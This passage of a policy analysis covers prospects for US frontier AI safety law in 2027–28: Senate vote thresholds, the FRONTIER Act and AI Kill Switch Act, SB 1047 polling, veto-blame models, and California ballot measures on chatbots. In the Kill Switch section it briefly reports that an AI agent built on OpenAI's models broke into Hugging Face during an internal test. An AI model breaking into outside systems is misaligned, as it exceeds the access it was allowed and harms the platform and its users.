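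Preemption also becomes harder as states pass more laws, as Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of regulation, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Officials, companies and voters get used to each new state law, and a federal bill has more to displace. State laws stay in force while the Senate fails to agree, so the 60-vote rule currently favours anyone who prefers them to a weak federal standard.

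### The votes needed in 2027

Lau and colleagues list 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate as of 1 December 2026, and at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, with three House seats unassigned. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill needs if every member votes and every Democrat supports it.

| Step | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
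| House: pass a bill | 218 | 259 | None |
| Senate: cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Senate: override a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| House: override a veto | 290 | 259 | 31 of at least 173 |

To override a veto, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans, or 28 if Democrats won all three unassigned seats. The Senate is the harder chamber for an override because they would need a quarter of the Republicans there, compared with fewer than a fifth in the House.

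These are minimum numbers. *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, a New Republic article that argues for ending the filibuster, puts the number of Republicans needed for cloture at four or possibly five, because John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, often departs from his party. According to the article, three Republicans might support some Democratic bills but a fourth almost never will, because whoever casts the sixtieth vote would face a well-financed opponent from the right in the next primary.

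Frontier AI safety may be an exception. Kennedy wrote a kill switch bill. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. Cruz and Thune were negotiating a duty of care, and Thune told reporters in September that Congress could set guardrails without hurting the country's position in the AI race. All four Republicans have supported some federal rule, and cloture would take four Republican votes. But they supported different rules, and a Republican who negotiates while his own party is in charge may be less willing to help a Democratic majority.

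Absences make it easier to override a veto but not to invoke cloture. If 16 Republican senators were absent, the 56 Democrats would be exactly two-thirds of the 84 who voted. Republicans who disliked a veto but did not want to vote against the president could therefore help override it by staying away. California legislators do not have this option.

### What Trump has said he would sign

Trump has given sponsors little reason to expect him to sign their bills. On 14 September 2026 he said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, and said the Senate proposal was unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it. In November an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, a Florida television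 station, noted that he had repeatedly said AI needs little regulation. After the election he also posted a picture of a campaign-style hat reading "VETO", according to *Dem Chris Van Hollen will abolish the filibuster as Senate majority leader* in The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet.

None of this is a threat to veto a particular bill, and the president's administration wants a single national standard. According to Biometric Update, its March 2026 framework said states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should remain free to enforce general child-protection laws. The president might therefore sign a bill with modest safety duties if it also displaced state laws. Sponsors cannot know this until the administration comments on a specific bill, much as California's legislators did not know what Newsom would accept in August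 2024.

Overriding a Trump veto would take far more Republican support than any frontier AI bill has had. In January 2026 most House Republicans voted to uphold his vetoes of two bills that Congress had passed without objection. Both bills dealt with local matters, and a bill on a national danger might keep more of its supporters. But the votes show that a bill's Republican co-sponsors may not vote to override a veto.

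For a bill that Trump opposes, the effective threshold is therefore 67 senators and 290 representatives.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed frontier AI safety bill in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses, and add duties as a developer grows.

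- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an audit every year.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to check continuously whether their safeguards were adequate.

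The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency or verification rules, and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order.

These powers go well beyond California's SB 53, which requires no audits and sets no minimum standard for a company's framework. But section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at existing statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, despite the word "new".

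The bill would therefore exchange states' freedom to go further later for stronger federal rules now. Democrats are comparing it with the state laws already in force, and as in the setter model, a good fallback lets them hold out for better terms. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but, because of its sweeping preemption, worse than nothing as written. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), 203 state lawmakers in 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze, and one safety group thought the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI.

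After the election, Trahan changed the terms. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum standard, displacing weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in place. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building new models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by late November.

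Each version has the votes to pass one stage but faces a problem at another. Democrats can pass a floor through the House without Obernolte, but they would need four Republican senators to vote for federal rules that leave companies subject to different state rules as well. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in early December that what matters to companies is "a harmonized national approach". A floor does not give them that, and Trump would have little reason to sign it.

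A federal ceiling, which bars stricter state laws, is more likely to win Republican votes and the president's signature than a floor, which allows them. If all 44 Republican senators supported a ceiling, it would need only 16 Democrats for cloture. But Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, has said he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and audit bill with a floor.

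However, some Republicans may accept a floor. Fiefia told the same December panel that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters like fraud and deepfakes. Hawley, Paul, Blackburn and Collins all opposed the 2025 moratorium. Sponsors would have to find out whether opponents of a ban on state laws would vote for federal duties. Paul probably would not, since he thought a kill switch requirement was too broad.

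### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower than the FRONTIER Act. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fines for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day.

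Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) questions whether the bill would have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it. An agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began in an internal test and used an unreleased model.

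Lieu wanted the bill passed before the old Congress ended on 3 January 2027. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the filibuster was a smaller obstacle than the committee, the leaders and the president. Trump could also have used a pocket veto on a bill that reached him after about 22 December, because Congress could have ended before his deadline to sign or veto it.

A bill that does not pass by then has to start again. In 2027 Lieu could get it through the House with Democratic votes alone, and a shutdown requirement is probably the frontier safety measure with the best chance of winning four Republican senators. Kennedy's support is not certain, because his bill would let the company decide whether to use the switch, while Lieu's would let a federal department order a shutdown. To win Kennedy's vote, sponsors might have to drop the government's power to order a shutdown, which is the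 part of the bill that would matter most if a company refused to act.

Publicly declared Republican support in the House is far short of the 31 Republican votes needed for an override. Moran is the only Republican sponsor of H.R. 9917 named at its introduction, and Crowell & Moring counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, though members can support a bill without co-sponsoring it.

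Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January 2027. He has proposed federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines. Unlike his California bills, these would need four votes from the other party in the Senate.

### Keeping or ending the filibuster

Democrats could end the 60-vote rule for legislation with 51 votes, so they could lose five of their 56 senators and still succeed. In 2022 two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, stopped an attempt to change the rule for voting rights bills, and neither is still in the Senate. But John Fetterman has changed his mind and now defends the rule, and other senators may privately agree with him.

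Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who ran against Schumer for Senate Democratic leader, said in November that a majority of senators should ultimately decide, and "that means 51 votes". RedState's *Van Hollen Admits What Will Happen to Filibuster If He's New Leader* (2026) quotes him as saying that the caucus would still have to discuss which measures a change should cover. He lost to Schumer on 1 December. Stella (2026), in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, reports that Schumer avoided a question that day about abolishing the filibuster. Thune has repeatedly refused to change the rule, even when Trump and Vice President JD Vance wanted Republicans to end it before the election.

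Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026) describes several positions among Democrats. Indivisible, a progressive organisation, wants the filibuster abolished on the first day of the new session. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would use reconciliation where it works, bring other bills to a vote, and abolish the filibuster if Republicans block them. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, objects that the rule is not in the Constitution and causes gridlock.

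Van Hollen has also suggested a compromise, the talking filibuster, in which senators who want to block a bill have to keep speaking on the floor. This would make obstruction tiring and public. The New York Times columnist Jamelle Bouie doubts that it would work, because the threat of a filibuster has often been enough to stop a bill. For a frontier AI bill, the result would depend on whether opponents were willing to speak for days, as Paul probably would be.

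*After Blue Tsunami, It's Time for Democrats to Destroy the Senate Filibuster*, an opinion article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, gives a reason to end the filibuster even if Trump would veto the bills that then pass. A bill that reaches him forces him to accept or reject it in public, whereas a bill that dies in the Senate leaves voters unsure whom to blame. If he vetoed a frontier AI bill, its sponsors would also learn what he dislikes from his written objections, and the override vote would put every member's position on record.

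Defenders of the filibuster argue that it slows down laws without lasting support from both parties. This argument has some force for AI safety, because developers plan years ahead and a law passed with 51 votes is easier for the next majority to repeal. Opponents can reply that the current alternative to a narrow federal law is no federal law, which is also unstable because states change their rules every year.

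Whether the Senate keeps the filibuster has limited effect on frontier AI law in 2027 and 2028. It would matter for a bill that Trump would sign but at least 41 senators would block. Republican senators are unlikely to filibuster a safety bill that he supports, so the blocking votes would more likely come from Democrats who oppose preempting state AI laws. In that case the 60-vote rule would protect those laws, as it may have done since 2025.

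Ending the filibuster could matter much more from January 2029. Under a president who favours frontier safety rules, passing them would depend on winning 60 votes in the Senate, or 51 without the filibuster. But ending it would also let a majority that opposes such rules repeal them, or bar states from passing their own, with 51 votes and a willing president. Supporters of AI safety who want the filibuster gone are therefore betting on which party will control Congress and the presidency when the most important bills come up.

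## Public opinion, and ballot measures that bypass the governor

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although every poll by the bill's supporters put public approval at 59 per cent or more. If voters punished governors for vetoing popular bills, public opinion could deter vetoes, which the threat of an override fails to do in California. Californians can also pass laws by ballot measure, which the governor cannot veto.

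### What the polls on SB 1047 asked

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulating AI, polled 1,000 Californians online on 9 July 2024. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents then read supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warning that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small developers. Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it.

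A month later the polling firm Bold Decision asked 1,005 likely California voters about the same bill. This time 28 per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it. The memo on the results, by Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, names no client, but the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the poll and The American Prospect treated it as the Chamber's. Respondents read three claims about SB 1047:

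- It would create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed.
- Small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats".
- Some people thought that such rules would drive investment and jobs out of California.

Poll respondents read nothing about the harms the bill was meant to prevent. They had also read in the previous question that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs.

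The claim about start-ups was misleading, because SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and expensive modified versions of them. The claim about an agency had more basis, because the bill still proposed one when the poll ended. Wiener dropped it three days later. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener called the question a push poll, meaning it was designed to change opinions rather than measure them.

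AIPI's wording was not neutral either. Few people will oppose a duty to take "appropriate precautions", and AIPI's version of the opponents' case included an accusation of fear-mongering. After such criticism, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the agreed wording, which mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI. In that poll, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

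Supporters commissioned other polls. In AIPI's *Poll* from early August, 65 per cent of respondents backed the bill. A co-sponsor of SB 1047 paid YouGov for a national survey. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) announced the result but did not give the question asked. The table lists the polls, all from 2024, by date.

| Date | Client or promoter | Sample | Support | Oppose |
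|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor | California voters | 77% | Not reported |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% wanted Newsom to sign | Not reported |
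| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

Support was 31 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in AIPI's July poll, and opposition was more than twice as high. The question wording probably explains most of the gap, since the polls covered the same state about a month apart. The two firms also drew different samples, and Bold Decision offered a "neutral" answer where AIPI offered "not sure".

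In the poll with Ball, the bill's lead shrank as respondents heard more of the argument. It led by 37 points on the first question. When respondents chose between longer arguments from each side, 54 per cent agreed with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents, a lead of 26 points. When they also learned who was on each side, including Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, the lead fell to 15 points, with 48 per cent in favour and 33 per cent against. This last question is probably closest to what voters would hear in a real campaign.

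These polls measure how people react to a description of a bill they may never have heard of. In AIPI's July poll, 52 per cent said Newsom should sign the bill, 14 per cent said he should veto it, and 34 per cent were not sure, even after reading about it. AIPI acknowledged in 2024 that AI was less prominent for voters than other issues.

AIPI also asked how a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect people's votes. Thirty-eight per cent said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill, 16 per cent said less likely, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference. People often overstate how much one issue affects their vote, so the real effect was probably smaller. The question did not cover Newsom, who could not run for governor again. Voters could have punished him only in a later campaign for another office.

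Public support did not prevent changes to the bill's text either. In early August, 56 per cent of AIPI's respondents wanted to keep the proposed state agency and 16 per cent wanted to remove it. Wiener dropped the agency ten days later, after pressure from industry.

GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of Massachusetts voters backed a bill that would require safety frameworks from major AI developers and includes provisions on outside auditors. Anthropic, which has supported several such laws, paid for the poll.

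### Vetoes staged for voters

If voters do punish vetoes, legislators may want to provoke one. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000), a working paper that the *American Journal of Political Science* published the next year, adds voters as an audience to the usual model. Congress sends the president a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, but voters don't know the president's and learn about them from the bill and his decision. The president wants to look moderate to voters, while Congress wants him to look extreme.

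Suppose existing law is at 0 on the strictness scale and the sponsors want 8. Voters think the governor's ideal could be 1 or 3, but the sponsors know it is 1. A governor whose ideal is 1 signs anything below 2, and a governor whose ideal is 3 signs anything below 6.

- If the sponsors care only about the law, they send a bill just under 2 and the governor signs it.
- If they also want to damage the governor, they can send a bill at 5. The governor vetoes it, and voters conclude that the governor's ideal must be 1, because a governor at 3 would have signed.

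Both sides would have preferred a law at 1.5 to no law, but the sponsors may choose the veto because it is worth more to them as a campaign issue. In the model, this is why vetoes happen even when everyone involved could foresee them.

Public attention also changes which bills a governor will sign. If a veto hurts the governor as much as moving the law one step further from their ideal, a governor whose ideal is 3 will accept anything below 7 instead of 6. In general, the governor's limit rises by the amount of harm a veto would do them. Sponsors can therefore get a stricter law if voters care about the subject, provided that the sponsors would rather pass a law than provoke a fight with the governor.

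Groseclose and McCarty tested the prediction that a president's approval falls after a veto. Using data from 1956 to 1992, they estimated that vetoing a major bill lowers a president's approval by about two percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a one-point fall in GDP. The estimate covers presidents' vetoes of major bills, so it is weak evidence about a governor who vetoes more than a hundred bills a year. National approval ratings also cannot show whether voters disliked the veto itself or the quarrel with Congress surrounding it.

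#### Later tests

Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, a newspaper study of six Congresses with divided government that excluded minor bills, found that most vetoes were predictable. Reporters or other observers treated 30 of the vetoes as sure, the president had threatened another 17, and 13 were uncertain.

To find out whether veto threats were bluffs, he applied the same method to 86 important bills that became law. None had looked sure to be vetoed, and only one was under a veto threat when it passed. So presidents who were still threatening a veto at that point almost always meant it.

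Gilmour reasoned that Congress can stage a veto only when it is sure the president will veto the bill, and that a sure veto can't result from uncertainty about the president. Even a sure veto might not be staged, since Congress may have had other reasons to pass the bill. By this test the veto of SB 1047 was not staged, because Newsom presented himself as undecided until late September. Legislators from his own party also had little to gain by making him look extreme.

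The situation in Washington will be different in 2027, because a Democratic Congress could gain politically from passing a bill it expects Trump to veto. Republicans would probably find a bill designed for that purpose harder to support, and an override needs their votes.

Williamson and Sievert (2024), in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, used a survey experiment to test how voters react to vetoes. A veto made some people think less of the president. But people who learned that Congress had provoked the veto, and people who knew more about politics, were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure. The effect did not differ measurably between parties. Sponsors who deliberately provoke a veto therefore risk blame if the president can persuade voters that they did so.

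*By All Means* (Reeves, Rogowski and colleagues, 2016) reports six survey experiments and finds that people support a president's use of the veto much more when the public shares the president's position. A president may therefore lose little public support by vetoing an unpopular bill.

There seems to be no direct test of whether governors lose approval after vetoing popular bills. The nearest evidence concerns related questions:

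- *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, a study of 48 states from 1971 to 2002, links the number of vetoes to governors' formal powers, the party balance of the legislature and the electoral cycle. The link with elections suggests that governors think about voters when they decide, though it does not show that voters react.
- *Does the Public Hold Governors Accountable for Policy Outcomes?* uses survey answers from more than 300,000 people between 2006 and 2018. People rated their governor higher when policy in their state matched their own ideology.

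Frontier AI safety is a small part of what people notice about state policy, so even the second finding suggests that a governor would lose only modest support by vetoing such a bill. The loss could be larger after a serious accident, when voters would have a reason to remember who had blocked the bill.

### The exit polls of November 2026

By the midterm elections, AI was a more prominent issue than it had been in 2024. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC News' exit poll said data centres were important to their vote for Congress, with 23 per cent calling them "crucial" and 33 per cent a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Crowell & Moring describe the same result as covering AI and data centres together. Voters worried about electricity bills and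 voters worried about losing control of AI could give the same answer to that combined question.

The 56 per cent doesn't show where the issue ranked, because voters in an exit poll can call several issues major. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor but that they were not the most crucial issue.

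It also doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But it is a correlation, and voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party that year.

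The same survey is the best evidence of why people object to data centres. As reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI or its industry. Local ballot measures reflect similar concerns. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 contests that Ballotpedia and CNBC counted in ten states, though other trackers gave different totals. Most of these voters were deciding whether a large building could go up near them, which is very different from deciding whether developers should have a duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

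However, opinions on AI and data centres are connected. CBS News exit polls found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. The results therefore suggest that a politician who blocks an AI safety bill now takes a greater risk than in 2024. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. No one asked those voters about audits, kill switches or liability, so the mandate does not extend to any particular frontier AI bill.

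At the federal level, the electoral risk would fall mainly on members of Congress. Trump cannot run again, but Republican representatives who vote to uphold a veto in 2027 would face voters in 2028.

### How a California ballot measure works

An initiative is a law that citizens propose and voters enact. Article II of the California constitution sets the main rules:

- Sponsors of an ordinary law must collect signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast for governor at the last election. An amendment to the constitution takes 8 per cent.
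- A measure that qualifies at least 131 days before a general election goes on that ballot.
- It passes if a majority of those voting on it vote yes. Neither the legislature nor the governor has to agree.
- The legislature cannot change the law afterwards without another public vote, unless the measure itself allows it.
- If two measures pass and conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails.

CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that the 5 per cent signature requirement came to 546,651 signatures for the November 2026 ballot, and that the deadline to qualify was 25 June. The number for 2028 will depend on how many people voted for governor in 2026. Neither Congress nor New York has an equivalent procedure.

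A credible ballot measure could also change what a governor will sign, because it makes a veto less final. Suppose again that existing law is at 0 and the governor wants 3, so the governor signs anything below 6. If a veto leads to a ballot measure at 8 with an even chance of passing, the outcome will be 5 steps from the governor's ideal if the measure passes and 3 if it fails, an average of 4. The governor should then accept any bill below 7. The effect grows with the measure's chance of passing, and it disappears if the sponsors can't pay for a campaign.

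### AB 1064 and the rival chatbot measures

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on the safety of children who use AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had written the bill, soon proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions, including new limits on the AI systems that children could use. The measure also included a ban on student smartphones in schools.

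OpenAI responded in December with its own measure, which closely followed a chatbot law Newsom had signed that autumn. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Both measures provided that whichever got more yes votes would win. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative and said the company wanted to block stronger protections.

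OpenAI's measure added little to existing law, but if it had won, it would have displaced the stricter measure, and the legislature might have needed another public vote to strengthen the rules.

In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent child-safety audits and stop advertising aimed at children. It would also have banned chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Common Sense Media gave up the smartphone ban and a rule against minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. CalMatters reported that the measure would amend the state constitution, but the signature requirement it gave, 546,651, is for an ordinary law. The 8 per cent requirement for a constitutional amendment would have been about 875,000 signatures.

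Other child-safety groups objected that the merged measure would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. After Common Sense Media met with them in February, the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition formed for that effort. Some organisations that the coalition approached said they had not known about OpenAI's role, and at least two withdrew.

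The legislature then passed SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It requires companion chatbot operators to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* describes it as the first US law to require independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments from chatbot operators. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

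Less than a year after the veto, California had a chatbot law with outside audits, which the merged measure had also proposed. It's hard to tell how much the ballot campaign contributed. The measure was put on hold in February and missed the June deadline to qualify, so Newsom was under no threat from it when he signed. He may have been responding to public concern about children and to the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Legislators named the law after Raine.

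The campaign's clearest effect was on OpenAI, which filed a rival measure in December, agreed to audits in January and supported the audit law in September. The company had a reason to compromise before voters could approve a stricter measure that the legislature could not easily relax. Because OpenAI was the largest chatbot company, its support also made the bill easier for Newsom to sign.

### Whether a frontier AI safety measure could work

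No measure imposing duties like SB 1047's on frontier developers has appeared on a California ballot. There is no clear report of a campaign for one, though a proposal that never gathered signatures could have gone unnoticed. After the veto, SB 1047's sponsors turned to a new bill, SB 53, which became law within a year, so they had little reason to pay for a statewide campaign.

Opponents' spending would be the most obvious obstacle. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million to pass Proposition 22, which largely exempted them from a state law on employment benefits for drivers. Frontier AI developers could afford a similar campaign. They could also propose ballot measures of their own. A developer that disliked SB 53 could ask voters to replace it with weaker rules, and the legislature could then have difficulty restoring the original.

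The two sides in a campaign would also compete over how to describe the measure. In the September 2024 poll that named prominent people on both sides, 48 per cent sided with supporters of SB 1047 and 33 per cent with opponents. If undecided people didn't vote, the measure would win with 59 per cent. Under the same assumption, it would get only 38 per cent with the Chamber's wording.

Ballot measures suit frontier AI badly when their text is hard to change. SB 1047 and SB 53 both relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and a threshold like that may fit poorly within a few years as training methods change. Sponsors can let the legislature make some amendments, such as those that strengthen the measure, but courts and legislators might disagree about which changes qualify. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the chatbot law that Newsom signed in 2025, raised the same objection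 to the merged children's measure. He wanted the legislature and governor to deal with the issue because he thought a constitutional amendment would set an unnecessarily high bar.

Rival measures would pressure the sponsors to moderate their proposal. If existing law is at 0 on a scale of strictness and the typical voter wants a law at 5, that voter will approve a measure at 8 when it is the only one on offer. If a company then files a measure at 4, that voter will prefer it. Voters can approve both, so the milder measure might not win, but the sponsors can no longer count on getting 8. They would have to move towards 5 or negotiate, as Common Sense Media did.

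Ballot measures are also slow. A measure would have to wait for the November 2028 general election unless the governor called a special election sooner. If Becerra vetoed a bill in October 2027, its sponsors would have until about the end of June 2028 to collect signatures and have them verified. Even if voters approved the measure, Congress could preempt it with a federal law, as it could SB 53.
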